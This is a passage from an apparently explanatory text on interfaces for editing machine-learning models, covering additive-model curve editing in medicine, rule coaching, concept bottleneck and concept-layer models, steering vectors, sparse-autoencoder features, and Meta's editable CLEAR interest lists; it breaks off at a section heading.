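score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ might be a patient's temperature, and f₁ is the temperature curve. For yes-or-no predictions, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies the odds. In the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, the age curve runs from −0.4 for patients in their twenties to 0.5 for those in their nineties. The difference of 0.9 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.5. Naive Bayes has the same additive structure because it multiplies ratios, which is the same as adding their logarithms.

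The curves are often staircases, because the program divides an input's range into bins and learns one value for each. An edit can therefore change some bins without changing the others. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies such models to genetic sequences, uses ten inputs and no terms that combine them, so its ten curves show the whole model. A histogram under each curve shows how many training examples fall in each part of the range. Someone editing the curve needs these counts because a sudden step based on only a few examples may be due to chance.

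Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, introduced GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves in a web browser. The user selects part of a curve and can:

- drag it up or down;
- replace it with a straight line;
- make it rise or fall steadily, with as little change as possible;
- level it to the value at either end, or to the average;
- set it to zero, which removes its effect.

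While the user edits, the program keeps recalculating the model's accuracy on a sample of cases. It can report accuracy for the whole sample, for the cases in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. Another panel shows how the people affected by the edit differ from the rest. The program records each edit in a history, where the user can note the reason for it and return to any earlier version. Before saving the model, the user has to review and confirm every edit.

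### What physicians changed

Two physicians on Wang's team used GAM Changer on medical models. One of them edited a model that predicted whether a child in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's temperature curve was high at both ends, as expected, but also had a peak near 96°F that made no physiological sense. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the dip because it could make very feverish children look safer than they were. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said.

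The physician edited the breathing-rate curve so that it never fell as the rate increased. This smoothed out the bumps but kept a plateau at moderately fast rates, which a straight line would have removed. Those rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who seldom need treatment for sepsis.

Some edits reflected values as well as medical knowledge. The model assigned a low risk to the lowest blood-pressure readings, which were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the risk anyway, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis. Wang and colleagues point out that the edit might go in the other direction in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

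In the pneumonia model, the team set the effect of asthma to zero. They also noticed that the predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to the level of patients 30 years younger, and raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The age edit lowered overall accuracy by only 0.0004. But that figure doesn't show that the model now wrongly classed two more survivors as likely to die among the 28 patients in the sample whom the edit affected, or that a disproportionate number of those 28 were women, who live longer on average.

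Curve edits can also compensate for known faults in the data. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) discusses records in which a missing heart rate appears as zero. This happens when staff leave out readings they assume to be normal. The researchers edited the curve so that heart rates from 38 to 125 carried about the same risk as the model had learned for zero. This avoided retraining the model, which might have introduced new problems.

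The medical examples show that experts can find and remove patterns they distrust, but not that patients do better as a result. Wang and colleagues planned to study the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. They also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, who enjoyed using it but had all volunteered and already worked with additive models.

The data scientists disagreed about what to edit in a model that predicted whether people would repay loans. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway. One wanted a steadier curve and expected other inputs to account for inexperience, while the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third would not change anything without asking a finance expert. Because reasonable people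 can edit the same curve differently, the notes in the edit history are as important as the ability to undo edits.

GAM Changer lets users overwrite a curve regardless of the data. *The Squealer* (2026), a software prototype, instead lets them add an imaginary data point and set how strongly it pulls the curve. The program then refits the curve to the real data and the imaginary point together. The imaginary point resembles the imaginary occurrences in EluciDebug. After refitting, the program makes a noise whose pitch depends on how much worse the new curve fits the original data, so the user can judge the fit by ear while watching the curve.

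### Correcting a rule by giving a reason

To adjust a weight or a curve, a person has to decide how much to change it. If the model is made of rules, they can give a reason instead. In machine coaching, a method developed by Loizos Michael, a person asks the program for its reasons and replies with better ones.

Suppose a filter puts a message in the hockey folder, and the user asks why. The program shows its rule that messages mentioning ice are about hockey. This message is about ice cream at a ballpark, so the user adds that "ice" followed by "cream" is not a sign of hockey. The program stores this counterargument as a new rule that overrides any existing rule that conflicts with it. The old rule still applies to other messages that mention ice. The user can also question a correct decision to check that the program reached it for a good reason.

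*Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts coaching with methods in which people attach a reason to each training example beforehand. A coach responds to what the program has learned so far, so they only need to supply the reasons the program lacks. Michael reports a proof that coaching converges efficiently and that, with high probability, the resulting model decides for valid reasons in a large fraction of future cases. But the coach decides which reasons are valid, so the model will reproduce the coach's mistakes. A hasty counterargument will also outrank a better existing rule until someone notices.

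*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when people rewrite a model's rules. The 43 participants worked with decision trees, branching series of questions such as whether a house is older than a certain age. The trees predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five inputs. The researchers trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline drawn from another part, so that the model and the guideline would conflict. Some participants could only read the model's rules, some could edit them by hand, and some could also have the program adjust the cut-off values or rearrange the tree.

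| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with the program's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | none | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Editing by hand moved the model towards the guideline but lowered its performance on the original data by 19 percentage points. With the program's help, people did better on both measures in half the time. Both groups of editors could also predict the model's decisions better than the readers. On the heart disease task, with the rules in view, the editors were right about 93% of the time, compared with 74% for the readers.

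The program's help probably mattered because people are better at choosing which factors a rule should use than at setting its numbers. In a preliminary study, participants knew that blood pressure was relevant to heart disease but not what reading should count as high. Chen and colleagues therefore let users keep the structure of their rules while the program tuned the cut-offs to the data. Users could also lock any value they didn't want changed.

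Like the word edits in EluciDebug, rule edits seem to be most useful early on. In a simulation of the heart disease task, a model needed 148 labelled examples to match the participants' edited rules. Chen and colleagues estimate that labelling them would take 16 minutes.

### Borrowing a simple model from a complex one

People cannot directly edit a language model with billions of weights, but a designer can use it to build a smaller model that people can edit. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest yes-or-no factors for a decision, such as whether a loan applicant has a good credit history. The language model then rates the outcome for up to 256 combinations of these factors, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm uses the ratings to estimate the probability each phrase stands for and to fit a weight to each factor and each pair of factors.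 For a new case, the language model judges which factors apply, and the weights determine the decision.

An editor can remove a factor by setting its weights to zero. In one illustration, removing credit history raises an applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. Telling a language model to ignore a factor is much less reliable. In tests by He and colleagues, such instructions removed between 6% and 43% of the factor's influence, while setting the weights to zero removed all of it by construction. Experts who edited the weights corrected 38% of the system's errors, while equivalent written advice to a language model that reasoned step by step corrected 12%. These last two figures count only corrected errors, not any correct decisions that became wrong.

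The guarantee covers only the small model. Deleting the weights for credit history does not stop the language model from considering credit history when it judges a related factor, such as whether the applicant is reliable with money.

### Inputs that overlap

The same problem can arise inside an additive model when two inputs carry much of the same information. Suppose a hospital records each patient's temperature with two thermometers that nearly always agree, and a fever should add 1.2 to the risk score. The model could put 0.6 on each thermometer's curve, 1.2 on one and nothing on the other, or 2.0 on the first and −0.8 on the second. All three versions make the same predictions for almost every patient.

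A doctor looking at the third version would see a curve on which fever lowers the risk, much like the asthma curve, and might reasonably set it to zero. The model had been right, but this edit would raise the score for every feverish patient from 1.2 to 2.0, more than doubling the predicted odds. The example is invented, but *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports the same pattern in artificial data. When one input was nearly a copy of another, the model learned curves that were almost mirror images and pushed predictions in opposite directions.

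Subtler overlaps also occur. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which three known inputs determined the outcome, then replaced one of those inputs with a closely related one. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, so accuracy was little help in identifying which model had the right curves. In another of their examples, adding a penalty for correlated curves did not fully solve the problem, because the curves remained related in ways the penalty did not measure.

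Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models that predict about equally well. If a strange dip appears in only one of them, it may come from how that model divided the effect between overlapping inputs. A designer can also remove near-duplicate inputs before training, or let people edit overlapping curves together. GAM Changer's panel on affected cases helps users notice overlaps, but they still have to decide what to do about the overlapping input's curve.

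### Too many terms to read

Additive models are often more accurate if they also include terms for pairs of inputs, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Age, for example, may matter more for patients with a certain disease. Average accuracy dropped from 78.6% to 71.0% when He and colleagues left such terms out. But ten inputs can form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a grid or heat map instead of a curve. In a study of 25 people, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that participants had trouble reading models with pair terms, and that self-described experts did no better. The evidence is tentative, because the questions about these models always came last.

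Pair terms also make edits easier to get wrong. If someone sets the asthma curve to zero, any term that combines asthma with age will still affect predictions. He and colleagues avoid this by deleting all of a factor's pair terms along with its own weight. Other editing tools should do the same, or at least warn the user about the terms that remain.

Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 endpoints so that participants could follow them, although the method could handle larger ones. The inputs also have to mean something to the person editing. A physician can say how a patient's risk should change between 103 and 104°F, but no one can say how a prediction should change with the brightness of the 400th pixel in a photograph.

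### When an edit lowers accuracy

A drop in measured accuracy may mean that the edit was a mistake, as with many corrections in AutoCoder, or that the test data contain the fault the edit was meant to fix. Asthma patients did well in the pneumonia records, so removing the asthma effect can lower the score while making the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

Chen and colleagues' participants faced a milder version of this conflict. Their hand edits were a failure when judged on the original data but an improvement when judged on the guideline's data. In practice, people often have only one set of data, collected before anyone saw a need for the edit. An editor who accepts a loss of accuracy should therefore be able to say what is wrong with the data, as the physicians could for asthma. Finding a rule more sensible is a weaker reason, because most participants in Chen and colleagues' preliminary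 study preferred rules that matched their own logic, even though the guideline's rules were more accurate.

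## Offering edits to concepts inside neural networks

A radiologist can tell whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur. A neural network that grades arthritis from the same x-ray computes thousands of numbers between the pixels and the grade. If one of those numbers represented whether there was a bone spur, the radiologist could check it against the x-ray and correct it if it was wrong.

Developers can get such a number in two ways. They can choose the concepts in advance and train the network to compute them, which can make it less accurate. Or they can search the activations of a trained network for a pattern they recognise, then work out what to call it. The second way takes less work, but the names are harder to trust.

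### A layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a network in two parts. One part turns the input into a short list of concept values, and the other predicts the answer from that list alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one to grade knee x-rays. They resized a layer of an ordinary network to ten units, each representing a clinical property such as bone spurs, calcification or narrowing of the joint space. During training they penalised errors in these ten values as well as in the final grade.

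Suppose the second part is a simple weighted sum, with concept values from 0 to 1 and grades from 0 to 3. (The numbers are invented.)

grade = 0.2 + 1.5 × spurs + 1.0 × narrowing + 0.3 × calcification

For one patient the first part computes 0.9 for spurs, 0.5 for narrowing and 0.1 for calcification:

0.2 + 1.35 + 0.5 + 0.03 = 2.08

The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0:

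0.2 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.03 = 0.73

The predicted grade drops from about 2 to about 1. She corrected something she could see, and the network recalculated the grade. Like the corrected amount in Yang's refund example, the edit applies only to one case. To change how much spurs count for every patient, someone would have to edit the weight of 1.5, which is possible when the second part is as simple as this one.

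Many networks pass on an unbounded score instead of a value between 0 and 1, so it isn't obvious which number should stand for "yes". Koh and colleagues had this problem with a second model, which identified birds from attributes such as wing colour. They set an attribute's score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training if the bird had the attribute, and to the 5th percentile if it did not. They also tried passing on probabilities, which can be set directly. Corrections worked better with probabilities, but without any corrections the model misidentified 22.4% of birds, up from 19.9%.

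### What corrections achieved

On the x-rays, the bottleneck model was about as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 of a grade compared with 0.44. It was less accurate on the birds, where it had to tell 200 species apart using 112 attributes. It misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

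The way Koh and colleagues trained the second part affected how well it responded to corrections. When they trained it on the true concept labels, it gave the best grades once all ten concepts had been corrected, because it had learned from correct values. When they trained it on the first part's estimates, it did slightly better without corrections. True labels are therefore the better choice for a designer who expects frequent corrections. In one version that put too much weight on the final grade, replacing the concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

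Later experiments also found gains, though some of the tests made gains easier to achieve. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that turns an image into a text caption and then classifies the caption. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong. But the researchers took the added concept from the correct class, so it partly revealed the answer.

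*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether the concepts' names matter. The researchers raised the values of the concepts present in each image, then repeated this with the labels shuffled, so that the same number of values rose but the names no longer matched. They concluded that the benefit depended on the names matching the values. Without this control, an improvement could simply mean that the network answers better when many of its concept values are high.

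Someone correcting concepts by hand also has to decide which ones to check. Koh and colleagues corrected groups of bird attributes in random order, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for concept models, therefore gives each model the same limited number of corrections.

Koh and colleagues took the corrections in their experiments from the true values in the data, not from experts at work. For the x-rays, most of those values came from a single radiologist. For the birds, the researchers assumed that all members of a species look alike and that nobody misidentifies an attribute, so they called the results optimistic. In Basu and colleagues' study of missed medical hazards, physicians judged the cases but did not make the edits. A busy radiologist will sometimes overlook a wrong value or enter a new one,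 so the gains in a clinic could be smaller.

### Values that carry more than their names

A concept's value should express only how likely the concept is to be present. Researchers call it leakage when the value also carries other information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) illustrates it with a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The network could be highly accurate even when its concepts provided almost no information about the answer. The concept values could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and small differences between them preserved enough information about the image for the second part of the network to find the answer.

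Training encourages this whenever the list of concepts leaves out something useful. Suppose that swelling helps to predict the arthritis grade but is not on the list. The network might learn to give the bone-spur value as 0.6 for a knee with a spur and no swelling, and 0.9 for a knee with both. The second part learns to use the difference:

grade = −1.5 + 4 × spurs

For a patient with a spur, no swelling and a true grade of 1, the model gives the spur a value of 0.6 and predicts a grade of 0.9. The radiologist sees that the spur is definitely there and raises its value to 1, which raises the predicted grade to 2.5. Her correction was accurate, but it erased the information about swelling, and she would have seen no warning on the screen.

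One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes such "hard" models, which leave much less room for extra information. Rounding reduces accuracy because the second part then lacks whatever information the list of concepts omits.

Another remedy is to put the missing information in a side channel of unnamed values alongside the concepts. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that this can make edits to the concepts incomplete. If the side channel also carries information about bone spurs, changing the bone-spur value will change only part of the information about them that the network uses.

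*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if corrections don't overwrite the leaked information and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own values. Some models come closer to this by representing a concept as a list of numbers computed for each input. A correction swaps one list for another, both computed from that input, so the leaked information about it survives.

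### When half a correction is worse than none

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that such conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. The second part learns from the first part's estimates, including its mistakes, and can come to rely on mistakes that occur together.

Correcting only one of two wrong concept values can make a network's prediction worse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that grade = 2 × spurs + 2 × narrowing, and that a knee has severe narrowing (1) and no spurs (0), which makes it a grade 2. The network computes 0.5 for each concept. Both values are wrong, but the errors cancel out and the prediction is 2. When a radiologist notices that there are no spurs and sets that value to 0, the prediction falls to 1. It returns to 2 if she also corrects the narrowing to 1.

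Verghese and colleagues tested how often this happens in bird models with side channels. They trained models on 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. One training method rewarded good predictions when every concept was correct, and it worked as intended once all 50 concepts were corrected. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point before then was higher than with no corrections. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what distinguished the species.

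Their remedy is to penalise harmful steps during training. The program picks a random set of concepts, treats them as already corrected, and corrects one more:

penalty = the average of max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it)

Only harmful corrections add to the penalty, each by the amount it raised the error. Training with this penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

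The harm was widespread but usually slight. On the scale of the training error, the worst point in an order of corrections was on average 0.0054 above the starting level, and the penalty reduced that to 0.0004. But these are averages over many birds, and individual predictions could have become much worse. Experts also don't choose concepts at random, so a developer should test partial corrections in the order that the interface leads people to make them.

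### Concept layers in language models

A language model needs far more concepts than an x-ray grader and has too much training text to label by hand. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling for Steerling-8B, the concept-layer model that Basu and colleagues later tested on medical hazards. A program extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens. The concepts come from web pages, computer code, mathematics and academic writing, although Basu and colleagues called them medical.

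The concept layer stands just before the step that chooses the next token. It replaces the activation at that point with a sum:

activation = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are the side channel. The final step is also a weighted sum, so the model's score for each possible token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts, which an interface could list. To limit leakage, the team often replaced the model's concept estimates with the labelled values during training, especially at the start. They also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

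Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, the company that built the model. They report that its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate how much the concept layer lowers performance, but in smaller experiments the loss did not grow with model size.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) compared designs by training small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A model that had to route everything through the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted side channel closed most of the gap, but it also cut the effect of corrections to about a third.

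The proposed design avoids much of this loss by training the concept part as if the side channel did not exist. The side channel then learns whatever is left over and cannot influence the concept part. Training also encourages the whole model to respond to a correction exactly as the concept part would. If setting "round" to zero lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, the whole model's score should also fall by 0.5. Corrections had about twice as much effect as with an unrestricted side channel, and the design predicted text better than the other concept models. These results have yet to be tested on a large model.

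The comparison also helps to interpret the disappointing results with Steerling. Basu and colleagues overwrote its concept values with zero or with more typical values. Setting each hazard concept to a high level seen in correctly detected cases corrected 19 of 85 missed hazards but lost 24 of 47 correct detections. Madsen and colleagues recommend a different edit, adding a concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers. When Barbiero and colleagues edited a small Steerling-like model this way to suppress a group of concepts, the probability of the related words fell close to zero. The medical results are therefore evidence against overwriting Steerling's concept values, but weaker evidence about the other method.

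Even a working layer can have too many concepts to review. Barbiero and colleagues found that about 500 of Steerling's named concepts, or 1.5% of them, accounted for nearly all of the named layer's influence on the next token. That is still far more than anyone could check while reading. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

### Finding directions in a finished network

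Most networks have no concept layer, so people who want to edit their concepts look for directions in their activations. The simplest such direction is a steering vector. To make one, a developer collects activations for text that has some property, such as politeness, and for similar text that lacks it, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result points from "not polite" towards "polite".

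A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property to start from. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each activation h from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of the matching internal feature. For any given token, most of the z values are zero. There are usually many more features than values in the activation. One widely available set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1, an open language model, has 32,768 features for each layer. A person or another language model then labels a feature by looking at the text where it is active.

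The edit is the same for both kinds of direction. While the network runs, the program adds a scaled copy of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + γe

Here e is the direction, scaled to a length of one, and γ is the strength. A positive γ moves the activation towards the property, and a negative one moves it away.

The effect on the output depends on how closely the direction aligns with each word. Suppose a coffee direction has an alignment of 0.5 with "espresso" and 0.2 with "tea". If the program adds it just before the final step with γ = 6, the score for "espresso" rises by 3.0 and the score for "tea" by 1.2. The difference of 1.8 multiplies the odds of "espresso" against "tea" by about six. The same γ can be weak for one direction and too strong for another, so Madsen and colleagues set it separately for each concept by dividing a fixed target by the direction's largest alignment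 with any word. With a target of 3 and a largest alignment of 0.5, the coffee direction gets γ = 3 / 0.5 = 6.

In the formula, subtracting a direction to suppress a concept lowers the score of every word aligned with that direction, but has the side effect of raising the score of every word that points the other way. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They fixed this by lowering only the scores that the concept would have raised.

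Where the two have been compared directly, finding concepts after training is less accurate than building them in. Koh and colleagues trained probes to read bird attributes from an ordinary network, and the probes got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. Being able to read an attribute also doesn't mean being able to change it, as with Basu and colleagues' probe.

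Autoencoder features can also be too small to matter on their own. Basu and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which about 1,455 were active on a typical token and 3,695 were associated with hazards. They raised only 20 of the hazard-associated features, which may be why no answer changed, even at double strength.

### Strength, fluency and the simpler alternatives

Turning up a direction usually makes its topic more obvious but makes the text worse. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a language model rated steered text on whether it expressed the intended concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. With the best strength for each concept, the average score for expressing the concept was 0.78. The best overall score, which also counted instruction-following and fluency, was only 0.20. The model still followed instructions well at moderate strengths, but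 both instruction-following and fluency fell sharply at high strengths. An interface should therefore limit a strength slider to the range that testing supports.

A developer may also not need the slider, because prompting and a little extra training often beat internal features on AxBench. Anyone can write a prompt without access to the activations, which steering requires.

One reply concerns AxBench's choice of concepts, which it took from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) rejects that list as unsuitable for its own experiments and instead uses 150 concepts, ranging from simple rules about output format to style and persona. It studies how to predict when steering will succeed, using 1.42 million texts generated with steering at many strengths. This could show which concepts suit a slider, but a different list does not by itself show that steering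 beats a prompt.

Another reply, from Madsen and colleagues, is that directions found after training are only estimates of how the network represents a concept. Steerling uses its concept directions to make predictions, so nobody has to estimate them. This is a reason to expect steering to work better with built-in concepts, but the AxBench result still holds for the many models that lack them.

The source of AxBench's concepts also matters because a feature's label could be wrong. Steering with a mislabelled feature will miss the labelled topic even if it has a strong and consistent effect on something else, so a poor score may be due to the label.

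### Labels that do not predict effects

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked the labels of features in Llama 3.1 against the features' effects. Some features behaved as labelled. One labelled as mentions of coffee was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

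Other features did not match their labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on the word "coffin". Lowering it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, so the feature seemed to respond to the letters "coff" regardless of the word's meaning. The table gives three more examples.

| Label | What happened when the researchers raised the feature |
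|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | The favourite drink became coffee at strength 5 and tea at 6, and the grammar began to fail at 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | The example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin, at every strength tried |

When features had similar labels, the labels were no help in choosing between them. One layer had five features about coffee, each with a slightly different label, such as "cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label. The matching feature had the strongest response for only two of the five lists. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but behaved differently.

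These mismatches arise because the program that writes the labels uses the text on which a feature is active, not what the model writes when someone changes the feature. A label can therefore summarize that text accurately but still be a poor guide to what changing the feature will do. Labels can also summarize the text poorly. For example, a feature labelled as being about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens.

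Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study doesn't measure how common such failures are, but it does show that an interface cannot safely use automatic labels as the names of its controls. The researchers recommend asking what changing a feature does, and how reliably, before asking what it represents.

Ronge and colleagues also question a finding from Anthropic, the company behind much of this research, that moderate steering hardly affected a model's score on a general test of knowledge. They reply that this would also happen if the features did very little, so a test for damage needs to be accompanied by a test for the intended effect.

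### Steering a planned drive

The same methods also apply to systems that act rather than write text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a driving model that uses one front camera. The model proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds, predicts how far each is from the path a good driver would take, and selects the best.

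In the last of the model's four blocks, 340 of the autoencoder's 384 features were active in at least one test scene. The researchers raised each feature in the 64 scenes where it was most active and recorded six measures: sideways movement, curvature, braking, acceleration, the gap between the two best paths' scores, and how widely the 50 paths were spread. They then combined four properties into a control score:

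control score = size × steadiness × agreement × selectivity

Size is the change in the measure, in standard deviations. Steadiness is how consistently the measure moves in one direction as the strength increases. Agreement is the share of scenes that respond in the same way, and selectivity is the share of the feature's total effect that falls on this measure. For the best braking feature:

0.715 × 0.941 × 1.000 × 0.715 = 0.48

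Of the 340 features, 254 scored above 0.01 and 68 scored above 0.1. The lower threshold is easy to pass. A feature could score 0.018 by shifting a measure by a fifth of a standard deviation, with a steadiness of 0.6, agreement in half the scenes and 70% of its effect falling on other measures. The 68 features are more promising candidates for controls, but they can't all be counted as ways to steer the car, because both counts include features that mainly alter how the model scores its proposals or how varied the proposals are. Those features don't necessarily change the path the model selects. The largest listed effect, three standard deviations, was on the gap between scores.

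Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether a feature's response to a scene predicts the effect of raising that feature. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which features responded. They then raised those features and measured braking. The responses predicted the direction of the effect in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation was only 0.17. In a similar comparison using unedited scenes, a feature's usual association with curvature predicted the direction of its effect only 40% of the time.

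The driving results show the same problem as the coffee labels. An engineer who found a feature that responds to red lights and offered it as a "brake more" slider would have only weak evidence for that name. The braking feature that scored 0.48 is a better candidate for the slider because the researchers measured its effect directly. But they used recorded scenes, in which the car never follows the altered path, so the study doesn't show what would happen after the first five seconds on a road.

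### Choosing a control

The table compares the options for someone deciding which to build.

| Control | Cost in accuracy | Labels needed | Access needed | How far to trust the name | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with no side channel | From none to severe, depending on what the concepts omit | Concept labels for the training data | Control of training | Well, if the second part learned from true labels and tests find little leakage | An accurate correction makes the prediction worse |
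| Concept layer with a side channel | Usually small | The same | Control of training | Less, because the side channel may carry the same information | A correction has little effect, or helps only after several others |
| Concept layer in a large language model | Modest in the one large example | Machine-made labels for a vast amount of text | Control of training, or an open model that has the layer | Only after testing each concept | The value changes but the answer doesn't, or correct answers change too |
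| Steering vector | None when off, and worse text at high strength | Examples with and without the property | The activations of a running model | As far as the examples differ only in that property | The model ignores instructions or writes badly |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | None when off, and worse text at high strength | None for training, but someone must name each feature | The activations, and an autoencoder for that model | Least, until someone measures its effect | A neighbouring topic appears, or nothing changes |

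A concept bottleneck suits a narrow task in which experts already share a vocabulary and can check each concept against the input, as radiologists can with a knee X-ray. For a model that already exists, a written instruction is the easiest thing to try. If that falls short, a steering vector is usually the better next step when the developer knows which property to change and can supply examples. An autoencoder is more useful for discovering properties that nobody thought to list.

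## Offering edits to text the system acts on

Unlike an internal feature, stored text doesn't need a label, because the system works from the words themselves. If a recommender stores the sentence "enjoys slow documentaries about the sea" and uses it to choose films, the user can read it, delete "slow" and expect different films. Assistants such as ChatGPT store similar sentences about their users. Agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps, store notes to use later.

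Text is the easiest modifiable form to read, but also the easiest to overrate, because the sentence about documentaries looks the same whether the program applies it to every recommendation, misinterprets it or never uses it. Unlike dragging a bar in EluciDebug, editing a sentence changes nothing until another component turns the words into behaviour, and the user can't see that happen.

### How Meta's recommender infers an interest

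The largest working example is CLEAR, which Guo and colleagues built at Meta. Parts of it have run for more than a year, and it now serves Instagram and Facebook. Instagram users can find it on a screen called Your Algorithm. Guo and colleagues all work for Meta, and the results in their paper come from the company's own data.

CLEAR adds a readable list of interests, such as "painting" or "reality TV", to an ordinary recommender and connects the two at several points. The recommender still runs on numbers that no user can read, and users see only the highest-ranked interests on the list.

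A language model proposes interests from a condensed record of the user's recent activity. Because the model can produce a fluent phrase that the activity doesn't support, the program checks each phrase against the user's history. One search compares the phrase with the content of the videos. Another places the phrase in a numerical space where videos that the same people engage with are close together, then looks for nearby events in the user's history. An interest stays on the list only if at least three events support it.

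Guo and colleagues measured the effect of this strictness by comparing the lists with reference profiles that a language model had written. Requiring three events instead of none raised the share of listed interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but cut the share of reference interests that appeared on the list from 46.2% to 28.7%. A user is therefore less likely to see a wrong entry but more likely to find a real interest missing, which she can add by hand.

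In a separate test, the program could match only 54.4% of the events in users' histories to an interest it had kept. The other events had no counterpart in the readable layer, although the recommender can still learn from them.

Guo and colleagues also asked 393 users to judge 7,261 displayed interests, and the users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% came from videos they had watched without being interested in the subject, and 29% were passing interests. Checking entries more strictly against viewing history would not reliably catch these errors, because the users did watch the videos. Only the user can say that the videos don't reflect her taste, which is a good reason to let her edit the list. The accuracy ratings don't measure whether the recommender acts on an entry.

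### From an edit to the feed

Suppose a user removes "reality TV" and adds "painting". The program checks the new text against Meta's content rules and shows an error if it breaks them. It then stores both changes as overrides, separate from the inferred interests. An inferred interest can expire when the user's activity no longer supports it, but an override stays until she changes it. This leaves open what should happen if her later behaviour contradicts the edit.

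She may never have watched a video about painting, so the program does not require past events for an interest that a user adds. It creates a permanent record for "painting", which all the later stages refer to, and looks for videos in four ways:

- a text search for the label and for rewordings that suit this user;
- a search for videos close to the label in the numerical space;
- a search for videos similar to any in her history that already fit the interest;
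- a model that generates suggestions for this user and this interest.

Another check discards off-topic videos. The rest join the recommender's ordinary candidates, where they would often rank low because the ranking model has no evidence yet that this user likes painting. CLEAR therefore raises their scores for a while and can reserve a few of the top positions for them.

A controller then counts the painting videos she has recently seen, including any that the ordinary recommender found by itself. It requests more when there have been few and holds them back when there have been many, so that one edit doesn't flood the feed. The controller never changes the recommender's weights, but the recommender keeps learning from what she watches and skips, so over time a successful edit may also influence the part she can't read.

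### What the edits changed on Instagram

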